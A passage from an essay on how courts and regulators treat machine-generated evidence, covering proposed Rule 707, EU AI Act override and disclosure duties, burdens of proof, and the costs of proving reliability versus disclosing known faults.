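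According to the National Law Review, the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that the system applied them reliably to the facts of the case. Under Rule 702, the judge must find each of these more likely than not. The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider whether the training data represent the people involved and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Under that approach, the classifier's good record on the old scanners would not be enough to admit its label for a scan from the new scanner.

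Critics disagreed about whether the rule would keep bad evidence out. In written testimony for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (*Evidence Rules Hearing*, 2026), Thomas Allman, a former general counsel, called the rule premature because parties might not routinely offer AI evidence without an expert. He preferred a separate rule that would presume unreliable black-box evidence inadmissible unless the party offering it had good cause. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, cited another group's description of the rule as a "pathway for admission". The worry is that lawyers would stop calling experts, whom the other side can cross-examine, and rely on the machine's output alone.

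Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit such evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the rule would add a requirement to something courts already allow. It could still lead more lawyers to offer such evidence without an expert, because they would have a recognised test to meet. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which fits a disease label better than a stored photograph.

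In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended taking no action yet and studying a revised text further.

### A right to override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. It does not address evidence in court. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

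People who are allowed to override an output also need to know when to do so. The hospital's doctors could already reverse any label, but doing so on the old scanners would have made matters worse. Article 13 of the same Act is therefore an important addition to Article 14, because it requires developers to tell users about known circumstances that may affect accuracy. Article 14 also gives the power to override only to the doctor, although the result affects the patient.

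The rules differ in what happens when nobody produces evidence about reliability:

| Rule | Who has to act | Result if nobody does | Who bears the likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 69 | The party relying on the computer | The court excludes the record | A prosecutor with a sound record |
| The presumption since 2000 | The party disputing the computer | The court accepts the record | A defendant facing a false record |
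| Proposed Rule 707 | The party offering the output without an expert | The court excludes the output | A party with a sound output |
| Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The output stands | The person the output concerns |

In all four situations, the developer or operator usually holds the best evidence of error. Only section 69 and Rule 707 put the burden on a party likely to have or be able to get that evidence. Even that party may depend on a supplier, as the Post Office depended on Fujitsu.

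### Presuming reliability and disclosing faults

The best argument for a presumption is that most computer records are sound and proving that each one is would be expensive. Computer evidence appears in many fraud and sexual offence cases and in huge numbers of driving cases, and the Ministry of Justice warned that requiring proof for every device could slow trials.

Whether proof is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Suppose proving reliability costs £2,000 per case and a wrongful fraud conviction does £1 million of harm. Proof is worthwhile if it prevents a wrongful conviction in more than one case in 500. If a wrongful driving conviction does only £1,000 of harm, proving reliability in each case is never worthwhile. A shared test could be, because a £200,000 test of one device used in 10,000 cases costs only £20 per case. But a learned model may need another test when there is a new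 version or a new scanner.

The prosecution pays for the proof, but an innocent defendant suffers most when there is none. A prosecutor who considered only the prosecution's own costs would therefore test too little, which is a reason not to let prosecutors decide how much testing is enough.

Disclosing known faults is much easier than proving that a system has none. Fujitsu did not need to show that Horizon was free of bugs to hand over its records of the bugs it had found. A defendant could search those records for a fault that matched the disputed shortfall. If there was one, the prosecution would have to show that the fault had not caused the shortfall. In undisputed cases, a court could still presume that the computer worked, but it could withhold that presumption from a party that had not disclosed its error records.

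A long list of bugs is not enough to discredit every output, since most of them may be unrelated to the case. Defendants may also need an expert to understand the list. For a learned model, useful records would include the model's version, its error counts for similar cases and the conditions under which the developer tested it.

A duty to disclose only known faults could also reward an organisation for not looking for others. If the hospital had never compared its labels with diagnoses for each scanner, it would have had no fault to report. The duty would have to cover the raw outcomes too, or require the hospital to audit the classifier whenever it installed a new scanner.
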